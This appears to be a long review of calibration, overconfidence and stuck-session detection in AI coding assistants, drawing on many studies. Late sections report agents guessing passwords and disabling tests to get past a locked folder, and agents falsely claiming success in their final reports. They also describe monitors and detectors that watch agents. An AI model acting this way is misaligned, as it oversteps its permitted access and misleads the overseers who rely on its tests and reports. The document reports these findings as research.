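An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it offers 100 fixes at 90% confidence and 60 work, its confidence is 30 percentage points too high.

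Researchers often summarise such gaps with the *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into groups with similar confidence, measure the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The example has only one group, so the error is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30.

The *Brier score* is the average squared error over all the answers:

B = average of (confidence − outcome)²

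The outcome is 1 for a fix that works and 0 for one that fails, and a lower score is better. Each of the 60 working fixes contributes 0.01 and each of the 40 failures 0.81, so

B = (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33

An assistant that gave every fix a 60% chance would score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into a skill score, here (0.24 − 0.33) / 0.24, or about −0.38. A negative skill score means the stated confidence is worse than quoting the average success rate for every fix. Germany's weather service regards a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

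The assistant that always reports 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the developer identify the 40 fixes that fail. Separating good answers from bad ones is called discrimination. It is usually measured by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A developer with one bug and one diagnosis needs discrimination most, because calibration alone describes only how well confidence matches accuracy over many fixes.

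### Where a confidence signal could come from

*Token probabilities* are the easiest signal to obtain. A model computes a probability for every possible next token as it writes, and software can average the probabilities of the tokens the model chose. Spiess and colleagues tested thousands of one-line completions from models such as GPT-3.5. Of the completions with an average above 90%, only 52% passed their tests.

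*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports the same problem in four small open models for code. On two sets of short Python tasks, average confidence was mostly above 90% for both working and failing programs. On a harder set, one model's confidence was slightly higher for failing programs than for working ones, and the tenth of its programs with the highest confidence all failed.

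A token's probability reflects how predictable the text is. A wrong program in a conventional style can be very predictable, while a new variable name gets a low probability because many other names would have worked just as well.

Measuring *agreement among repeated answers* requires asking the same question several times. Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled up to ten programs per task and compared 17 measures, including several based on agreement. The best measure for each combination of model and task set had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70, but no measure was best for every combination. Measures based only on similarity between the programs had an AUC of at most 0.63.

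Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree doesn't help when it makes the same mistake every time. Claude has attributed the problem to rising demand whenever Anthropic's cache broke, so ten answers would probably all have recommended more servers.

*Stated confidence* is the easiest signal to get, because a developer can just ask for it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repair 120 one-line bugs, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.60.

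Stronger models are overconfident too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks typically require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the chance it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73% but achieved 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. The AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.58, so the estimates hardly distinguished good patches from bad ones.

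Estimates made before any work began had slightly higher AUCs for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success and listed the main risk as uncertainty about the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a number reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For example, one patch added a field to a list of data to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that later code would still leave the field out of the result, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about as much for working patches as for failing ones, so its estimates distinguished the two no better than before. The other two models lowered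 theirs more for failing patches, which is encouraging but could be chance.

*A trained predictor* learns from past answers whose outcomes are known. The simplest kind rescales the model's own confidence score, which can almost completely fix its calibration. Rescaling cut the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, but it doesn't improve discrimination. Rathnasuriya and Yang rescaled one model's token confidence and reduced its Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248, but the skill score was only about 0.001. The rescaling in effect gave every program roughly the model's average success rate.

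Rescaling can also fail on kinds of tasks it wasn't fitted to. When Spiess and colleagues fitted it to one-line completions and applied it to whole functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28.

A predictor may do better if it uses the model's internal states. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes an internal signal that, across 225 programming problems, was higher on average for correct code than for buggy versions. The signal separated the two less reliably when the bug was subtle. Rathnasuriya and Yang also found internal differences between passing and failing programs that didn't show up in token confidence. These results are early, and a developer using a commercial assistant can't read its internal states.

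*Test results* differ from the other signals because they depend on what the program does. They are still imperfect, as the wrong fixes from Google's FlowAgent showed. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks that experienced engineers had checked by hand.

A passing test should raise confidence only if it would probably have failed without the fix. The midnight report on the quiet night didn't meet that condition. An agent can often check this by running the same test on the unpatched code, and could report the result alongside its confidence.

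### Does confidence fall after a failed fix?

An assistant's confidence in a diagnosis should fall a lot after a developer reports a failure, as the earlier calculation with invented success rates showed. The most direct test would be to ask the assistant how sure it is before and after the report, but the available experiments measure something slightly different.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row, which they could accept or decline. A model earned a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each, and kept earlier results in its context. GPT-4.1's predictions of its own success barely changed with experience. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its predictions somewhat and declined many more contracts,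 which raised its profits. Every model still expected to succeed more than half the time. But these failures were on different tasks, and a second failure on the same bug should reduce confidence more.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for an estimate after every step of longer tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

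Kaddour and colleagues found a drop instead. The table shows average estimates at three points in a run and in the ordinary review afterwards.

| Model | Actual success | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | Review of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

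Average confidence fell almost equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, and the two averages stayed within five points of each other, so the growing doubt did little to distinguish them. The doubt also disappeared once there was a finished patch to look at. The two studies may disagree because they used different models, or because Kaddour's team told the model to look for signs of confusion.

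Feedback can lower confidence without making it more accurate. In the memory tasks of *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), corrections made models less confident overall, but the drop had little to do with which answers were right.

Token probabilities can even rise for an output that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied six small models that call software tools. After a call had failed and the error message was in the context, all six became more likely to write the same call again. They repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the increase came from having the call in the context, much as planted errors led to more errors in the experiments described earlier. In a code-repair test, the error message itself made the models slightly less likely to write the failed program again. During an error spiral, a high token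 probability may therefore only mean that the assistant has already written something similar.

### The incentive to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess confidently because of how companies train and grade them. Training on text teaches a model to write plausibly, but some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern. According to the paper, the model will therefore produce plausible wrong dates even if the training text contains no errors.

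Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Companies that compete on these scores end up with models that guess. Coding benchmarks likewise give a patch that fails the tests the same score as no patch.

Kalai's team proposes telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns, on average,

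*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

One reply is that penalties help only if the model can estimate *p*. Barkan and colleagues' contracts penalised failure, and the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but did badly because those estimates were too high. Rathnasuriya and Yang gave models an explicit option to abstain, but the models didn't reliably use it on the programs they got wrong. Both experiments changed only the instructions, so *training* with penalties might still work better.

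Some evidence also suggests that later training affects confidence and discrimination separately. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two models before and after training to follow instructions. Both became more confident in their failing programs. Discrimination didn't improve in one, but its AUC rose from 0.44 to 0.57 in the other.

A more theoretical objection concerns how an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a "fact". According to *Innovation* (2026), the definition covers anything that could appear in the source documents, true or not. That would be a poor definition for debugging, since no document contains the cause of the midnight orders bug. Debugging also differs from a quiz because the assistant can suggest a measurement instead of guessing or abstaining.

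### What people do when they see uncertainty

A well-calibrated signal helps only if developers use it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting uncertain code helps people repair it. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each worked on three flawed completions from Codex, an early OpenAI model, with ten minutes for each. One completion had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens with the lowest probability, and one had them on the code most likely to need editing. To predict the edits, the researchers had asked other programmers to repair the same completions and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed.

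| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability code | Code likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting low-probability code had no clear benefit. People worked faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones, and added less code than with no highlights. The difference in tests passed could be due to chance. The edit-based highlights also changed what people did with the marked tokens. Without highlights, people kept 54% of those same tokens.

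This was a best case, since the predictor had data from people repairing exactly the same code. Highlights also can't mark code that is missing. One completion failed to handle a special case, and three of the nine people who had edit-based highlights for that task overlooked it. Similar numbers of the other participants also overlooked it, but several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

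*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested uncertainty expressed in words. The researchers asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For some of them, the AI hedged half its answers, chosen at random, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but…"). The table shows the share of questions people got right.

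| What people saw | All questions | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedging | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedging | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedging | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedging reduced participants' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and clearly improved their accuracy. Impersonal hedging had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. The hedges were random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people check, since participants searched the internet more often after a first-person hedge than after a plain answer from the same AI. Even with hedging, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who never saw its answers.

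An assistant that is right six times in seven would give people less reason to check its answers, so random hedging would waste more of their time. Hedging that reflects the assistant's real uncertainty is more promising. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), researchers changed the uncertainty wording in models' explanations, and people became better at judging which answers to trust.

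Constant hedging may also lose its effect. Kim's participants answered only eight questions, too few to show whether people stop noticing the hedges. One of Vasconcelos's programmers, who saw probability-based highlights every two or three lines, called them noise and said "I completely ignored it". Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid hedging, because people who saw the first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system.

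The words an assistant uses to express confidence greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% that began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on 68% of answers with "I'm fairly sure" but only 52% with "I'm pretty sure", though most people would struggle to explain the difference.

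A number is less ambiguous, but it can make a poor estimate look reliable. GPT-5.2-Codex's average of 73% would badly mislead a developer who took it literally. After rescaling, the estimate would be close to 35% for nearly every patch, which is a reasonable *p* for the first attempt but gives little information about the bug at hand. Vasconcelos's participants also didn't want percentages. One felt no difference between 80% and 90%, and another would have thrown away a whole completion with a low score, including its good parts.

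More recent studies leave the question open for debugging. In a board-game experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that hedged descriptions reduced acceptance of an AI's wrong moves by 20.7 percentage points, which was only just statistically significant. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) studied 34 people with programming experience, but varied the AI's explanations instead of the uncertainty it displayed. People trusted the AI most when it explained its reviews in detail, yet agreed with it most (89%) when it gave only comments and a recommendation. The extra detail may have given them more to question. Because people can agree with a wrong review, these results don't show which version led to better decisions.

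### A percentage or a list of rival causes?

An assistant can be confident in a patch without being confident in the diagnosis behind it. The lock in the midnight-orders example may have been good code, and an assistant could rightly have been 95% sure that it would keep the two jobs apart. But if the assistant gave the collision theory only a 30% chance, the lock had about a 29% chance (0.95 × 0.30) of fixing the report. A highlighting tool would have drawn attention to the lock's code, which had nothing wrong with it.

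*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes confidence in one step from confidence in the whole run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent estimate the chance of eventual success at every step, because many different steps may be acceptable. That estimate is closer to what a developer wants to know, but when a fix fails, it doesn't show whether to doubt the patch or the diagnosis.

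The assistant could list the most likely causes and an observation that would tell them apart, instead of giving one percentage. For the midnight orders, it might suggest checking whether the missing orders are in the table and running the report's query by hand in the afternoon. The estimates in this example are invented.

| Possible cause | Estimate | What the developer would see |
|---|---|---|
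| The two jobs collide | 60% | The query returns all the orders |
| The query covers the wrong hours | 25% | The orders are in the table, but the query leaves them out |
| The import job loses orders | 15% | The orders are not in the table |

These estimates favour the wrong cause, but the observation would still have exposed the mistake. If the check takes three minutes and a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 5%. So the query is worth running whether the assistant gives the collision a probability of 60% or 90%. For this purpose, the assistant only has to include the right cause in its list, which is much easier than giving calibrated estimates.

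That standard can still be too high, because an assistant can't list the query's hours if it hasn't identified them. A long list also causes problems, as the "neutrality" of GPT-4o mini's suggestions showed in the Eiffel study. Two or three ranked causes with one quick check would avoid most of these problems. Nobody seems to have compared such a list with a percentage alone in a debugging experiment, but several of Vasconcelos's participants asked for the reason behind the uncertainty. The reason matters in the bug-hunting reviewer example because a developer can't do much to verify a 25% estimate, but could quickly check whether later code leaves out the new field.

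## When should the assistant itself suggest stepping back?

A developer in an error spiral usually doesn't know it, but the software around the assistant has a record of the whole session. It could check that record for signs of a spiral and suggest a different approach. The case for doing this depends on how reliably it can recognise a spiral and how much harm a mistaken warning would do.

### What the software can observe

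The simplest sign is repetition. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the software running the agent inserts a reminder after five identical tool calls (commands such as reading a file or running a test) in a row. The calls must match exactly, so an agent that varies its command slightly each time never triggers the reminder.

Comparing error messages is more flexible. *TokenEconomizer* removes numbers, memory addresses and file paths from an error so that two versions of the same failure match. In 60 profiled tasks, nine of the ten failed runs and 36 of the 50 successful runs repeated an earlier error. A warning at every repeated error would therefore have interrupted 45 runs, only one in five of which failed. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), 71% of successful agent runs recovered from at least one error.

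Software can also compare versions of the code to find edits that undo earlier ones, or changes that keep growing while the tests still fail. *TokenEconomizer* forces a very long run to stop only if the run has edited several files or the same files repeatedly, has produced at least six error outputs, and has repeated earlier failures. This rule would not have stopped the midnight-orders spiral, whose patches spread over three files, because the report job never printed an error.

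In such a case, the developer's messages are the main evidence, but they often give no clear sign of frustration. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found a usable sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only about 8% of interactions by 372 professional developers. In the editor study by Tang and colleagues, negative feelings accompanied corrections of the assistant (24.2%) more often than reports that a fix had failed (11.0%). A calm report of a repeated failure, such as "three orders are missing again", is therefore probably better evidence of a spiral than an insult.

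A pause is harder to interpret because the programmer may simply be thinking. For that reason, the experimental assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) offers help after a long pause in both typing and cursor movement.

These signs show that work is going badly, but not that the diagnosis is wrong. A better detector would look for observations that contradict the diagnosis, and the record often contains some. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs that had gone wrong. In 68 of them (72%), evidence against the mistaken belief or action appeared before the visible symptom. Agents acted on it in only seven runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. When something did prompt agents to respond, they usually retried or made a new plan based on the same belief, so the loop recurred in another form.

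### How accurate are the detectors?

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Meta has used on its own engineers' coding agents. A language model periodically reads the session and checks for loops, departures from instructions and repeated tool errors. If it finds one, the software gives the agent a note that the engineer doesn't see. The team required at least 80% of detections to be right. The detector found one of these problems in 29% of about 43,000 sessions, and a loop in 5.2%.

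Agents recovered from 94% of the reasoning problems, mainly loops, in sessions that needed a single note, and from 74% in sessions that needed several. "Recovered" means that another language model classified the next 15 steps as showing clear progress and no repeat of the behaviour, which is much easier to achieve than fixing the bug. In a 15-day experiment on live traffic, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often when the system was on, so the benefit seems real but small.

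*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) reports a larger gain. A small model checks each action the agent proposes, then either allows the action or redirects or pauses the agent. With this model, Qwen3-Coder solved 44% of tasks on a small benchmark, up from 30%. But feedback can disrupt an agent that is doing well. When Wang and colleagues tested an earlier feedback system, a weaker agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, while a stronger agent's fell from 66.6% to 63.4%.

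Their own monitor predicts failure from the agent's recent steps. When false alarms were limited to about 10% of successful runs, it caught 32% to 51% of failing runs, depending on the agent, and 62% to 85% of its alarms were correct. Companies that run the models could also use a model's internal activity. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), monitors based on internal activity predicted failure better than monitors based only on behaviour.

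Even a correct alarm may not show what to do next. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for a failure. If the bug is hard, a person should probably take over. If the model is weak, a stronger one may help. If a capable model has had a bad run, trying again makes the most sense.

Detectors trained on runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUC of about 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. A score based only on how often *other* models had failed to fix the same bug reached 0.92. Adding the detectors' output to that score and the model's identity gave no measurable improvement. The detectors had mostly learned to recognise hard bugs and weak models, so their alarms are a poor reason to recommend another attempt with the same assistant. The result doesn't rule out that a detector could work by checking whether anyone has tested the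 diagnosis.

### Why a good detector can still be wrong half the time

Suppose that 10% of sessions are spirals, and that a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 10% of the other sessions. Out of 1,000 sessions, it correctly flags 80 of the 100 spirals and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 others. Only 80 of its 170 warnings, or 47%, are right. In general, the share is

(*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

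where *b* is the share of sessions that are spirals, *r* the share of spirals caught and *f* the share of other sessions flagged.

| Sessions that are spirals | Spirals caught | Other sessions flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 10% | 34% |
| 10% | 80% | 41% | 18% |

The fourth row uses the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' monitor on Qwen3.6-27B. About 70% of its alarms for that agent were right in their experiment, where a third of the runs failed. If fewer runs failed, most of the same monitor's alarms would be wrong.

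The last row shows a detector that checks after each of five attempts, with a 10% chance of a false alarm each time. If the checks are independent, it will flag 41% of healthy sessions at least once. A product therefore needs a limit on false alarms per session, not just per check.

Hospitals have long experience with frequent warnings. According to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% need no action. Estimates vary widely, partly because studies define false alarms differently. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3% of alarms were false.

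Nurses describe learning to ignore alarms. One nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said that if the same alarm kept sounding for days, "I would just press the button to silence it". Another recalled that a patient's blood pressure suddenly fell while a colleague had her back turned, and nobody noticed in time because somebody had silenced the alarm. In a survey cited by *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue can lead staff to silence or ignore alarms, though this figure doesn't measure how often they do so.

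Evidence from aviation is more reassuring. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts, but the researchers found no sign that controllers there ignored true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers were watching the traffic themselves and often acted before the alert. A developer who believes the wrong diagnosis has no such independent view, so false warnings could do more harm in debugging.

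### What the warning should ask for

A warning that is right 47% of the time can still be worthwhile if ignoring a false one costs little. Suppose a correct warning saves *S* minutes and a mistaken one costs *k* minutes. Warning then pays if the share of correct warnings is above

*k* / (*k* + *S*)

The table assumes that a correct warning always saves 30 minutes. The costs are invented.

| Suggestion | What a mistaken warning costs the user | Minutes | Share that must be right |
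|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the untested assumption | Reading a sentence or two | 0.5 | 2% |
| Asking for one decisive observation | Running an unnecessary check | 3 | 9% |
| Taking a break | Losing the thread of the work | 10 | 25% |
| Reverting the code | Redoing useful changes | 10 | 25% |
| Starting a new conversation | Explaining the problem again and repeating useful work | 15 | 33% |
| Asking a colleague | Fifteen minutes each for two people | 30 | 50% |

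If one warning in five is right, as with repeated errors in the *TokenEconomizer* tasks, only the first two suggestions are worth making. If 47% are right, every suggestion except asking a colleague is worth making. In practice, though, the suggestions would save different amounts of time. If the bug is hard for every assistant, asking a colleague might save an hour, which lowers the threshold for suggesting it to 33%, while starting a new conversation might save no time.

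This is a reason to start with a suggestion that takes little effort and propose something more drastic only if the failures continue. In the midnight orders example, the assistant could have responded to the second failed attempt by asking the developer to run the query by hand.

Asking for an observation also fits the study by Anderson and colleagues, in which students usually got unstuck through their own insight. Wink's hidden notes can't prompt such an insight because the engineer never sees them.

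*TokenEconomizer* already works in stages. If its language model classifies the agent as stuck with high confidence, the software first suggests trying something different, and it normally ends the run only if the agent gets stuck again. Used alone, this feature cut costs by 7.1% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.4% with Claude Opus 4.8. The share of tasks solved rose by 1.5 percentage points with Sonnet and fell by 1.4 with Opus, so the main demonstrated benefit is lower cost.

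### Making people think first

An assistant could also require the developer to think before it gives another answer. Designers call such steps *cognitive forcing functions*. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

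Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

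The forcing steps clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people without AI did. Overall accuracy barely changed, presumably because people who rejected more bad suggestions also rejected some good ones.

Participants found the systems with forcing steps more complex. They were slightly less keen to use them, rating their willingness 3.62 out of 5 compared with 3.78 for the systems without the steps, but that difference could be due to chance. The drop was larger and statistically significant (from 3.75 to 3.44) among people who enjoy demanding thinking, although they gained at least as much from the steps as other participants did. Experienced developers may well belong to this group. When the AI was wrong, people did worst with the systems they trusted and liked most, so user ratings are a poor guide to whether such a feature works.

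After a second failed fix, the assistant could ask the developer what they think the cause is and what would disprove it. Most sessions would never reach that point, so asking then would annoy people less often than asking before every answer. Nobody seems to have tested this on stuck developers.

### Speaking up unasked

The closest field evidence comes from Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*. Fifteen professional developers used an assistant that offered unrequested advice on code quality during five days of ordinary work. It spoke up 229 times, at three kinds of moment:

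| When the assistant spoke up | Offers | Developer looked at the suggestion | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer saved a finished change | 155 | 52% | – |
| After an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

(Developers ignored the remaining offers.)

The worst time to interrupt developers was when they had declined an edit, which is the moment most like a failed fix. One developer said the offers to improve code felt "like advertisement". This is discouraging, but these developers weren't necessarily stuck, and a message about the bug they were working on might be more welcome.

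The researchers attribute the difference to timing, since developers who have just saved a change have finished a piece of work and are ready to review it. A developer in an error spiral may never reach that point, but the moment after a test result is also a natural break, and a better time to suggest stepping back than the middle of an edit.

### Admitting failure and handing back

An agent working alone may have to decide when to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) by adding obstacles to solvable repair tasks. For example, they made the source folder read-only, so that only someone with higher privileges could unlock it.

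When a task needed outside help, agents encountered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, after about eight steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and 34.0% continued until they used up their 80 steps. Some tried to guess passwords or disabled the tests.

The researchers then gave the agents a tool for handing the task to a person and instructions on when to use it. The share of agents that used up their steps fell to 6.7%. Agents could already end a run by marking the work as unverified, so the improvement came from offering an explicit way to ask for help. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, but a monitor that reminded it of the evidence raised its handoff rate from 16.3% to 42.5% on a separate set of tasks.

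The same tool would probably help less in an error spiral, because a wrong diagnosis can seem to work, whereas a locked folder produces an error message every time.

Handing a problem back also takes someone's time. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), each request that needed the user took about five minutes. A separate agent handled 96 of 125 requests before they reached anyone. Chen and colleagues found that 74.1% of their agents' handover reports gave the recipient enough information to act on. Most of the rest didn't fully explain what the agent had already done or checked.

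An agent's admission of failure is worth taking seriously. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with what had happened. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed success, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. Claims of success are weak evidence, since in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete with no shortcomings had failed, compared with 65% of all steps.

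In principle, companies' published rules support admitting failure. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks a confident wrong answer below no answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to report that it sees no way to do a task as specified, and describes this as better than getting around a safeguard. These principles don't settle how many fixes should fail before the assistant suggests stepping back. The Claude Code advice to start again after two failed corrections is more specific, but it is addressed to the developer.

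Some tools let the agent pause and ask the developer a question. Baumann and colleagues show an agent offering a choice of workflows this way. An agent could similarly ask whether to try another patch or test the diagnosis.

### Three objections

*Experts may find the warnings patronising.* The dismissed offers and the ratings from people who enjoy demanding thinking are indirect evidence for this. But developers don't object to every interruption. In the *From Delegation to Action Approval* survey (2026), the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). About two thirds of those who gave this reason wanted the agent to check with them when instructions were ambiguous. A question about the bug is probably easier to accept than a remark about the developer's persistence, although nobody has compared the two.

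*Capable agents may quit too early.* In Chen and colleagues' experiment, some obstacles cleared after two failed tries, but agents handed back the task without a patch in ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Srinivasan and colleagues also found that letting an unfinished run continue almost always worked better than restarting it. These results are a good reason not to end runs automatically at the first sign of trouble. They count less against a suggestion that the developer can decline. On tasks without obstacles, Chen and colleagues' reminders made no clear difference (50.3% solved without them and 49.0% with them).

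A vendor paid by use plausibly has a reason to prolong sessions, since failed runs made up 17% of the tasks profiled for *TokenEconomizer* but 32% of the spending. There seems to be no public evidence that any vendor has deliberately prolonged a session or held back a warning. A vendor that charges a flat subscription has the opposite incentive, because a long spiral uses computing power and brings in no extra money. Customers who pay by use can also run their own detector, since *TokenEconomizer* works from outside the agent with Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool.
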